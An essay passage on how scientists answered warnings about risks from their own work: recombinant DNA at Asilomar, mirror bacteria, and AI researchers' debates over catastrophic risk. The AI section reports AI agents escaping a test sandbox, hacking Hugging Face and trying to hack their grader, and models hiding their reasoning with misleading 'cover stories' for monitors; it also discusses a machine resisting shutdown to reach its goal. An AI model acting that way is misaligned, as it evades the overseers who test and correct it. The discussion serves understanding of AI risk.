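The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Opening the conference, David Baltimore of MIT called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group had drafted a statement urging an international treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers left it out of the conference's conclusions. Baltimore explained that participants disagreed about whether the issue was practical or a philosophical one about the right to free inquiry.

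Professional self-interest may have shaped the decision to leave out biological weapons, but so did a shortage of time, since the scientists had three and a half days to agree on laboratory rules. The omission looks worse in hindsight because the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. But Baltimore has since said that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones.

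Many of the participants knew a lot about genes and little about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. Anderson was doing boundary work, and he was irritated because he thought the moratorium had banned his own research. But his criticism had merit, because lack of knowledge can make experts too worried as well as too calm.

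Watson had changed his mind by the second day and called for an end to the moratorium without the strict rules the working group wanted. Maxine Singer of the NIH, who had helped write the 1973 letter to the Academy, immediately asked him what had changed in the six months since he had joined the call for a moratorium. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, feared that the recommendations would harden into legislation.

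On the third evening, lawyers told the conference how an injured employee might sue and how government agencies might take control. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show the world that they could finish what they had started. The organisers worked through the night on a statement. It allowed most experiments to resume, with safeguards that depended on the estimated danger, but asked scientists not to do some at all. One safeguard, championed by Brenner, was to use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

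Only four or five people voted against the statement, and not all for the same reasons. They included Watson, Lederberg, Cohen and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Kourilsky later regretted that the conference had included no ecologists with a broad view of the environment.

### The 1976 guidelines and their critics

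The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed, maximum-security laboratories (P4), and required weakened bacteria for the more worrying experiments. They also banned a few experiments. Researchers funded by the NIH had to follow the guidelines, but companies did not.

The critics complained mainly about who had written the rules. In *Dealing With Experts*, an article in Science for the People's magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) objected that most members of the NIH panel were already using the technique or planned to. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that critics were particularly irritated that David Hogness, who was cloning fruit-fly genes in bacteria, led the subcommittee that drafted the guidelines. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped Watson and Crick work out the structure of DNA,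 said of Asilomar that the "incendiaries formed their own fire brigade".

Chargaff also made a more serious argument, that "you cannot recall a new form of life". He thought scientists had no right to risk irreversible changes in nature to satisfy their curiosity. That argument does not depend on the danger being likely. But Chargaff had despised molecular biology for years, so professional loyalties may have influenced him as much as they influenced the field's defenders.

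Robert Sinsheimer is harder to explain in that way. He was a molecular biologist who chaired the biology division at Caltech, and in the 1960s he had welcomed the prospect of deliberately changing human genes. But in 1976 he worried that scientists were breaking down a natural barrier between bacteria and higher organisms, with unpredictable consequences for evolution. He wanted the work confined to a few high-security sites. His fear was reasonable at the time, but biologists have since found that DNA often moves between species in nature, which makes the laboratory combinations less novel than he supposed.

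Park and Thacher offered a version of the identity explanation at the time. They argued that many medical scientists measure the value of their work by its contribution to human welfare but cannot control the social causes of disease, so they have an incentive to believe that new technology does good on its own. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a 2025 history, adds a little evidence by reporting that scientists disliked the term "genetic engineering" partly because it drew attention away from the field's "humanistic potential". Both observations are plausible, but neither shows that pride in helping people made any scientist misjudge the hazard.

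The evidence that molecular biologists wanted to keep control is clearer. Sidney Udenfriend, who directed the drug company Roche's institute of molecular biology and sat on the NIH's advisory committee, warned of "brush fires" if communities helped decide what was hazardous. He said scientists would be opening themselves up to "all kinds of things" if they let outsiders question their work on DNA.

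When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, the city council held crowded hearings, imposed a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research, and set up a review board of residents. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, a homemaker and two physicians. None of the members had a professional interest in the research. They heard 75 hours of testimony from both sides.

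Sheldon Krimsky, a member who later wrote a history of the controversy, said the board noticed that many claims of safety rested on analogy and evolutionary theory instead of data. It still let the research go ahead, under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's. The board members were outsiders whose careers did not depend on the research, and after months of hearing the critics they came fairly close to the biologists' position. This makes it less likely that professional loyalty alone produced that position, although the board still depended on experts for its information.

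### Three meetings about the hazard

Scientists reconsidered the danger at three meetings between August 1976 and January 1978. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that researchers had taken from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and grown in laboratories ever since. Virologists and specialists in gut bacteria met first, in Bethesda, Maryland, to discuss the hazard and how to test it. A larger group with more experts on infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977.

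The Falmouth participants considered what a bacterium needs to cause an epidemic. It must survive outside the body, colonise the gut, resist the body's defences and spread from person to person. Each of these abilities depends on many genes, and K-12 had apparently lost several of the abilities. When British researchers swallowed large doses of K-12 or gave them to volunteers, the bacteria soon disappeared. Samuel Formal of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research had given K-12 genes from the bacteria that cause dysentery, and it still did not cause disease. This was a fair test because it could easily have had the opposite result. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told the NIH that the participants unanimously agreed that recombinant DNA experiments could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

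Some participants complained that people were reading too much into this. K-12 might still make a laboratory worker ill, even if it did not start an epidemic. It might also pass a plasmid to hardier gut bacteria, which could then spread. The participants had not agreed that these hazards were negligible.

Much of the reassuring evidence predated 1977. Anderson and a colleague had presented data at Asilomar on how rarely K-12 passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, and Fredrickson says one of the working groups there had considered the matter, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on it. The main change was in who examined the evidence. The new judges knew more about infection, and most of them had less of their reputation invested in gene cloning, although many also depended on the NIH for money.

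The meeting at Ascot, England, in January 1978 was less independent. Tooze organised it with Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, two NIH virologists who were already testing the hazard. EMBO had been pressing the NIH to relax its rules on cloning viral DNA. After three days, the virologists concluded that cloning viral DNA was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. The comparison made sense in most cases, since scientists often cloned only part of a virus. But Pollack's original fear was that a gut bacterium might carry viral DNA into people by a route the virus could not take, and only an experiment could show whether that was possible.

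### The polyoma experiments

Rowe and Martin's team did that experiment with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. The test was very sensitive because polyoma infects mice so easily that even a tiny amount usually makes them produce antibodies. Working in a P4 laboratory, the team inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and bacterial viruses, and put these into weakened K-12 bacteria. They gave mice the bacteria by mouth or by injection, then checked the mice for antibodies.

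None of the mice that swallowed the bacteria became infected. A single copy of the viral DNA inside a plasmid was harmless even when the researchers injected it, unless they cut it free first. But some injected preparations with two copies joined end to end did infect mice, because the mouse's cells can extract one complete copy from the pair. Even these were far less infectious than polyoma itself.

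EMBO sponsored a separate experiment with mouse cells in culture. Cassata and de Chadarevian report that all the recombinant molecules were less infective than polyoma DNA alone, most of them significantly so.

A Grist column on research by the historian Susan Wright accuses the Americans of fudging the test. It quotes the transcript of a 1976 NIH meeting where they planned the test. One scientist conceded that using bacteria known to cause disease would make more scientific sense, but said it would take them in the wrong direction politically. Another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The scientists wanted a simple result that would satisfy the newspapers and let them get back to work.

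The transcript is the clearest evidence in this case that scientists' wish for a reassuring answer influenced how they looked for one. The experiment still had value, because most laboratories were using K-12 and needed to know whether it was dangerous. A test with a tougher bacterium would have answered the different, more cautious question of what might happen if the DNA got into other strains. The column's claim that no major journal published the troubling results is also wrong, since Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published their findings in *Science* in 1979.

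However, the public summary overstated the findings. According to the column, the NIH announced at a press conference that year that this form of research was "perfectly safe", although the researchers had tested only one virus in weakened strains of one bacterium.

### Did interests or evidence produce the consensus?

Wright (1994), in *Molecular Politics*, argues that the biologists' interests produced the consensus before the evidence could justify it. In her account, scientists who wanted to escape controls narrowed the question. In 1974 they had asked about many kinds of harm from many organisms, but by 1977 they were mostly asking whether K-12 could start an epidemic. They then treated a reassuring answer to that question as an answer to the others. Considerable uncertainty remained throughout, so the science alone could not have determined the policy.

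The order of events supports her. The NIH's revised guidelines of December 1978 relaxed many of the controls and suggested that people who wanted special precautions should bear the burden of proof. The first full reports of the mouse experiments appeared about three months later. EMBO's advisory committee had said in February 1976, before its own experiment began, that rules should be no stricter than the American ones.

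Delay also risked putting scientists behind their competitors. Tooze told an NIH hearing in December 1977 that Europeans were already doing experiments that American rules prevented, and Europeans had themselves feared falling behind since 1974. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976 to use the technique commercially. Yi reports that scientists in San Francisco broke the guidelines during the race to clone insulin. Meanwhile, members of Congress were debating several bills to regulate the research, none of which became law.

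Participants in the debate reply that they followed the evidence as it improved. Their best example is Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama. In 1974 he had stopped some of his own experiments and circulated a 16-page memorandum asking for even tighter restrictions. He then spent more than a year breeding a strain of K-12 that could not survive outside the laboratory, and learned how weak the ordinary strain already was. Although he had expected to find a hazard, he wrote to Fredrickson in April 1977 that he had come to think work with K-12 posed almost no danger to people. Watson, in contrast, turned against the controls within months, before most of this work had been done.

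Discoveries about genes also helped ease the alarm, but not all of them were reassuring. In 1977 biologists found that many animal genes contain extra stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium with a random piece of animal DNA would rarely make a working protein. The same year, Boyer and his colleagues got *E. coli* to make a human hormone from an artificial gene. This showed that bacteria could make potent foreign proteins if scientists designed the genes properly, which was promising for Genentech but did not address concerns about toxins.

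In reply, the participants also point to the record since then. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments in twenty years with no documented harm to public health. No such harm has been documented in the thirty years since. Most of the work took place after the NIH had lifted nearly all the controls, so containment cannot explain the good record. The fear that ordinary cloning in *E. coli* would cause epidemics or spread cancer was a false alarm.

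This record shows that the biologists were right about the hazard, but it does not show that they had enough evidence in 1978 to be sure. A profession can reach a true conclusion partly because it suits its members, and Wright's documents suggest that this happened here. The evidence that self-interest played a part is strongest for how quickly scientists relaxed the rules and how confidently they reassured the public, and weakest for the central claim about K-12, which experts on infection had good independent reasons to believe. The record also does not settle the questions the organisers kept out of Asilomar, such as deliberate misuse.

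Berg later said that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks. He did not think they had been wrong to stop, because in 1974 they had no data to go by.

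## Why did some mirror-life researchers stop their own work while others objected?

Paul Berg put off an experiment that his laboratory had already planned, whereas the biologists who turned against mirror life in 2024 gave up a goal that nobody was likely to reach for at least ten years. They gave it up because specialists in infection and immunity could find no good reason to think that mirror bacteria would be safe. Most of the scientists who object do not want to make mirror bacteria either, but they oppose limits on earlier-stage research, which in some cases is their own.

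Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life almost always uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed DNA. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. The main concern, according to WHO (2026), is that mirror bacteria might therefore escape both immune systems and natural predators. They could then infect people, animals and plants, and do irreversible damage to ecosystems.

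### The plan to build a mirror cell

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation to fund. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told MIT Technology Review of mirror bacteria, "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool" (Ornes 2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

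That year the foundation funded Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, Michael Kay of the University of Utah and their colleagues to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant at $3 million, while Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* gives a total of about $4 million. Kay hoped for what he called "stealth therapeutics", drugs that last longer because the body's enzymes cannot break them down (Salon (2025)). Adamala told Zadeh that anyone who could make a mirror cell would understand every step needed to make life.

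In 1992, soon after chemists made the first mirror-image proteins, two chemists at Purdue University warned in *Science* that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". Smith quoted their letter at a 2025 workshop, in *Opening remarks*. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told Ornes that biologists had not taken the danger seriously because a mirror organism seemed purely theoretical.

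Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. The chemists and synthetic biologists also did not know how far each other's work had progressed. Lack of knowledge explains their early confidence fairly well, since there is no sign that they considered a warning and rejected it. Their excitement may still have kept them from looking for one.

### Who raised the concern

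The concern came from outside the group. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had been collecting research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, to study biosecurity. Esvelt had pioneered a way of spreading a genetic change through a whole wild population in 2013, and he soon argued against using his own invention for profit until there were proper safeguards.

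In February 2022 Esvelt described the problem to Relman over dinner near Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took it to ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew well, with the same hope, but none of them could reassure him. Through late 2023 and early 2024, he, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and a group that included Adamala asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat.

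Adamala told Zadeh her change of mind was "very gradual", and told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first. Glass seems to have changed his mind faster. In early 2024 Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy, visited him to go through the arguments and counterarguments. Glass began to feel ill. He realised that much of his work over 20 years "could be setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe".

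The immunologist Timothy Hand, who had not been at the 2019 meeting, told Ornes that he was unworried at first because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that other cells must detect an invader before the body makes antibodies. Those cells use receptors that are handed, so they might miss a mirror bacterium altogether.

These scientists changed their minds by combining facts that specialists in different fields already knew, and none describes a new experiment. Their inquiry could have reassured them, because they took their concern to people who knew enough to refute it. But the inquiry consisted of expert argument, not measurement, and a foundation that looks for catastrophic risks had prompted it.

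### What the warning asked for and what it cost

On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala, Kay and Glass, published their warning in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. In the passage GMWatch quotes, they recommended a ban on research meant to create mirror bacteria and asked funders to state that they would not pay for it. They wanted both measures to cover even organisms with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

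The researchers who stopped their own work did not ask chemists to stop making mirror molecules. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a summary from Glass's institute, JCVI, recommends continuing that research because it does not directly enable anyone to create mirror bacteria.

The exemption made it much easier to stop. Kay could go on developing mirror-image drugs, and Adamala and Glass could go on building synthetic cells from ordinary molecules, to which they had devoted much of their careers. They still gave up something they cared about. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass write that they had looked forward to seeing mirror cells succeed in the coming decades, and that they rarely call for bans. They also write that scientists may be able to get any benefit of mirror life in another way. That view may have helped them decide to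 stop, and it may also have become easier to hold once they had stopped.

### The case against limits

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, is the most prominent critic of restrictions. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, a *Nature* commentary, Zhu (2025) writes that prohibiting the creation of dangerous organisms "should be uncontroversial". He accepts that the properties that make mirror molecules useful as drugs could make some mirror organisms harmful, but he objects to restricting basic research now.

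Zhu argues that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. His group took nearly four years to make one mirror-image protein fragment, and nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Two of the scientists behind the warning, writing for Think Global Health, estimate that mirror organisms are 10 to 30 years away. That is a good reason to think there is time to decide, but it is not evidence that a mirror organism would be safe.

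Limits could also hold back drug development. Zhu reports that researchers are developing dozens of mirror molecules as possible drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. He compares an early ban to prohibiting alternating current before cities had electricity, or gene cloning long before it produced insulin. But molecular biologists did pause some cloning experiments in 1974 and still went on to produce insulin, which weakens the cloning comparison. Alternating current is also a poor comparison because people can switch it off.

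Some critics question the danger itself. They point out that glycans, the complex carbohydrates in cells, exist in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognise both. A mirror bacterium would contain glycans, so it might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins alone. This argument directly addresses Hand's fear, and researchers could investigate it using only molecules. Another critic, D. Perrin, complained that the *Science* article had neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria (AAI (2025)).

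Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would survive in nature, because they would face fierce competition and could not use most of the available food. "You can't just be not of this world and thrive," he told Zadeh. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, which summarises a New Scientist report, describes a 2026 modelling study that reached a similar conclusion. Other researchers think the study underestimates the risk. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the technical report, told Zadeh that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough to support mirror bacteria. In his view, the bacteria would grow slowly, but their numbers would still rise because so little would kill them.

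Other objections are about priorities. Ellington puts mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Alexander Titus, a member of a US national commission on biotechnology, says it distracts from biological threats that people can already measure. Both could be right about where to spend money next year even if the warning about mirror life is accurate.

### Whose laboratories the limits would reach

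The recommendation in *Science* would not by itself have stopped Zhu, who distinguishes his research on mirror molecules from attempts to make a living organism. But a ban on mirror ribosomes would stop work his laboratory has been doing since 2016. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and the laboratory is trying to make a simplified mirror version because it could produce possible drugs much faster than existing methods. Adamala and others see a mirror ribosome as the natural place to stop, and Glass told Zadeh that if someone made one, the estimate of 10 to 30 years would no longer hold.

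UK government analysts suggest another possible limit, on the size of mirror DNA. It would allow the short strands that researchers use in drugs but, depending on where regulators set it, might affect the use of mirror DNA to store information, which Zhu's group has also studied.

Zhu proposes a different checkpoint, the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He suggests that this would leave enough time to write rules against harmful mirror organisms. Adamala and Glass are working towards that kind of cell. Zhu's proposal would therefore let him continue with the ribosome. Adamala's would end his project but apparently not restrict her present work.

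Each proposal suits the person making it, but that does not show which is better. Ellington's view is useful because he doubts the danger. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop, attributes to him the point that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line. If even a sceptic can see a reason to stop there, Adamala's proposal probably has merit beyond being convenient for Adamala.

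### Did people's stakes decide which side they took?

People's positions on the ribosome roughly follow what they stood to lose. Zhu had spent years working on it and declares competing interests in his commentary. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes two founders or executives of companies that develop mirror-image drugs, who also played down the concern. Sven Klussmann of Aptarion Biotech warned against restricting research too early, and David Van Valen of Aizen Therapeutics called most of the concerns "overblown". The scientists who stopped could keep most of their research. Many of the others who signed the warning were ecologists or immunologists who had never planned to build a mirror cell.

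Beliefs about the danger fit this pattern less well. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, called the concerns "very theoretical" and thought bans premature, although her profession works to prevent biological disasters. Kay could have feared that the alarm would harm the mirror-image drugs he works on, but he signed. Glass had two decades of work to defend, so he should have been among the hardest to persuade if professional identity reliably made experts dismiss risks. The chance to take an honourable part in preventing the disaster may have helped persuade him, and he went on to help brief governments.

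The people giving the warning have interests too. Coefficient Giving helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the scientists founded to study the risk. Zadeh connects the foundation's priorities with longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future matters greatly. On that view, even a very small chance of extinction can outweigh large benefits today. Esvelt reasons similarly when he says no economic gain is worth risking humanity's entire future. Two scientists could therefore agree about the evidence but disagree about whether to stop, even if neither is protecting a career.

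Zhu does not dismiss the risk either. He accepts that mirror organisms might be harmful, wants more research, and has joined more than a dozen other scientists in a voluntary pledge not to create dangerous molecules or organisms. However, his checkpoint would show how close scientists were to making a mirror organism, not how dangerous it would be. He does not say what finding would persuade him to give up the ribosome. Adamala and Glass are equally vague about what they would accept as "compelling evidence" of safety.

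### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Official bodies have mostly agreed with the warning about whole mirror organisms. UNESCO recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, though it cannot enforce one. In March 2026 a scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" (United Nations University). Several American funders have said they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the main British funder has gone less far, only adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

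The National Academies have not settled the scientific question. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested and sponsored their workshop, and the proceedings record what individual speakers said without endorsing it. The proceedings are not an independent assessment like the Ozone Trends Panel's. One speaker said significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and another said it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. Speakers left open how quickly immune systems would respond, whether predators could attack mirror organisms, and whether such organisms could survive in nature.

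Neither side has been proved right, because nobody can test the whole hazard without making the organism. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA could feed altered bacteria to mice and look for infection. Mirror-life researchers can test only parts of the question, for example by exposing animals or lab-grown tissue to mirror molecules. A strong immune response would weaken the case for alarm, but would not show what mirror bacteria might do in soil or the sea. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. That might help scientists find an escaped organism, but would not tell them how to stop it.

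## How have AI researchers answered warnings about AI, and why did some change their minds?

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines began to think they would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". AI researchers have mostly answered such warnings by arguing that human-level AI is remote, that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, that engineers will make AI safe as they build it, or that the warnings distract from harms AI is already causing. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, stopped finding these answers convincing in 2023, mainly because language models had improved much sooner than they expected. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with them for that work. He did not change his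 mind, because he thinks language models are a dead end.

For about six decades after Turing's lecture, machines were too weak for most AI researchers to care about the question. It became a public dispute in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than any person, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave similar warnings. None of the three was an AI researcher, so AI researchers could easily treat the worry as an outsider's mistake. They had a harder time doing so with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who agreed with the warnings.

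### Is human-level AI too remote to worry about?

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The objection is serious, because if nobody knows how a human-level system would work, safety researchers may spend years guarding against the wrong kind of system. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a version of the same objection, asking whether anyone could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew.

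Russell replied that companies and universities were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he suggested that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, responded to the warnings with a poll. In 2016 he asked 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, which he defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it later than that, and 25% said never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent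 AI was a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in the same magazine that he had asked only about timing, and argued that a danger more than 25 years away can still be worth preparing for.

The 10 years have passed, and the fellows were right about them. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that even the two companies' unreleased models have not surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. But an Anthropic mathematician used one of those models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its own successors. His position gives him an interest in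 describing AI as powerful, but the proof does not depend on his word.

A machine that is good at mathematics may still lack other human abilities, so superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may be some way off. That is no longer a good reason to postpone safety work, as Amodei thinks it was in 2023. He writes that slowing down to study the weak models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong.

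### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, thought that people who gave these warnings were confusing intelligence with ambition. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that humans seek dominance because it helped their ancestors survive. They said that AI did not evolve, so it would have no such instinct unless somebody built one in. This is a good argument against films about robot rebellions and against anyone who assumes that intelligent machines must have human desires.

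Russell replied that a machine could resist people without any instinct to survive. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He thought the danger came from a capable machine pursuing a goal that leaves out something people care about. LeCun answered in an online debate that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Both men therefore accepted that a badly chosen goal could be dangerous, but they disagreed about how hard it is to choose a good one.

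In July 2026, a large group of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, tried to hack the program grading them, and sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. If he is right, the agents had nothing like an animal's instinct for self-preservation, as LeCun had argued, and did harm without it, as Russell had argued.

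LeCun blamed the incident on OpenAI's sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. He called the sandboxes leaky and "horribly designed", and told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That claim conflicts with Amodei's description unless LeCun means that the agents were pursuing the score they had been told to maximise. In that case, he is describing the kind of failure Russell warned about, in which a machine follows its goal by means its designers did not want.

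### Will engineers make AI safe as they build it?

Engineers have made many dangerous machines safe by building them, watching them fail and correcting the faults. LeCun often compares AI with jet aircraft. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that AI improves gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

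*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out this argument in more detail, drawing on an interview LeCun gave to the podcaster Lex Fridman. LeCun argued that new technologies have always prompted countermeasures, and that no one would keep a decisive advantage in AI for long because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry. If a hostile AI tried to manipulate someone, he said, that person's own AI assistant would be at least as smart and would block the attempt, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email.

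They compared this with an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from the worst failures. Yampolskiy objects that people can learn from a failure only if somebody survives it. Airlines could investigate crashes because each crash killed a limited number of people.

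Events in 2026 give each side some support. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken out of tests, paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. This is how LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe. He also has a good case that competent engineers could have prevented the escape. But if ordinary precautions would have been enough and OpenAI did not take them, engineers may not make AI safe even when they can.

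Other evidence from the companies is harder for him to answer. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. An aircraft part does not behave differently during an inspection. If models keep getting better at deceiving their testers, engineers may find fewer faults even as the faults become more serious.

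### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but think researchers are worried about the wrong dangers. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* summarises an article in *The Atlantic* by Alex Reisner, who attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in San Diego in 2025. Reisner heard Bengio warn that future AIs might deceive their makers and that people might misuse AI to influence public opinion. He complained that Bengio did not mention the fake videos already influencing public debate, or seriously address the harm chatbots were doing to some users' mental health.

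The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar argument in a keynote there. When an audience member objected that researchers already knew about problems such as chatbot addiction, she replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction". Legislators and journalists have limited time, and present harms have identifiable victims. A company may also prefer to discuss a hypothetical disaster, for which nobody is yet liable, rather than a product that is hurting people now.

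Bengio argues that one set of rules can address both present harms, such as discrimination and fraud, and catastrophe. Governments could require companies to register powerful systems, test them and let auditors inspect them. He had worked on present harms for years before he began to worry about extinction, so the accusation that he ignores them is not entirely fair.

The distraction argument is about priorities, so it could be right even if the catastrophic risk is real, and it is not evidence that the risk is small. Public health scientists who saw lead paint as the priority made a similar argument against limits on leaded gasoline, but leaded gasoline turned out to matter too. The Hugging Face attack also makes the distinction between present harms and catastrophic risk less clear, since it was a small present harm and an example of a company losing control of its AI.

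Koçak and colleagues found that such differences over priorities and values account for a fairly small part of the dispute. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, then compared optimists' conclusions about existential risk with pessimists'. About 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts and 11% were about values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

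The analysis covered what the guests said, not why they believed it, so professional identity could still have influenced either side. It can influence people more easily here than in a dispute over present facts. People can measure the lead in a child's blood, but they have to guess how a machine that does not exist would behave, and they can easily lean toward the answer they want.

### What changed Bengio's mind

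Bengio describes his own change of view in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls that he had worked on AI since 1986, mostly as a pure science of intelligence, and had accepted the usual reasons for not worrying. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to enjoy great benefits long before any danger arrived. He also expected human-level AI to use quite different methods from his own, so it seemed difficult to design safeguards for it yet.

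In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not fully taken in what it meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to the risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data.

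This affected him more than it might have affected someone outside the field. He had published papers arguing that language models lacked something they needed for deliberate reasoning, and had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. If larger models were already closing part of the gap and his own research might close the rest, human-level AI could be near. His confidence in his research therefore made him more worried, and he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

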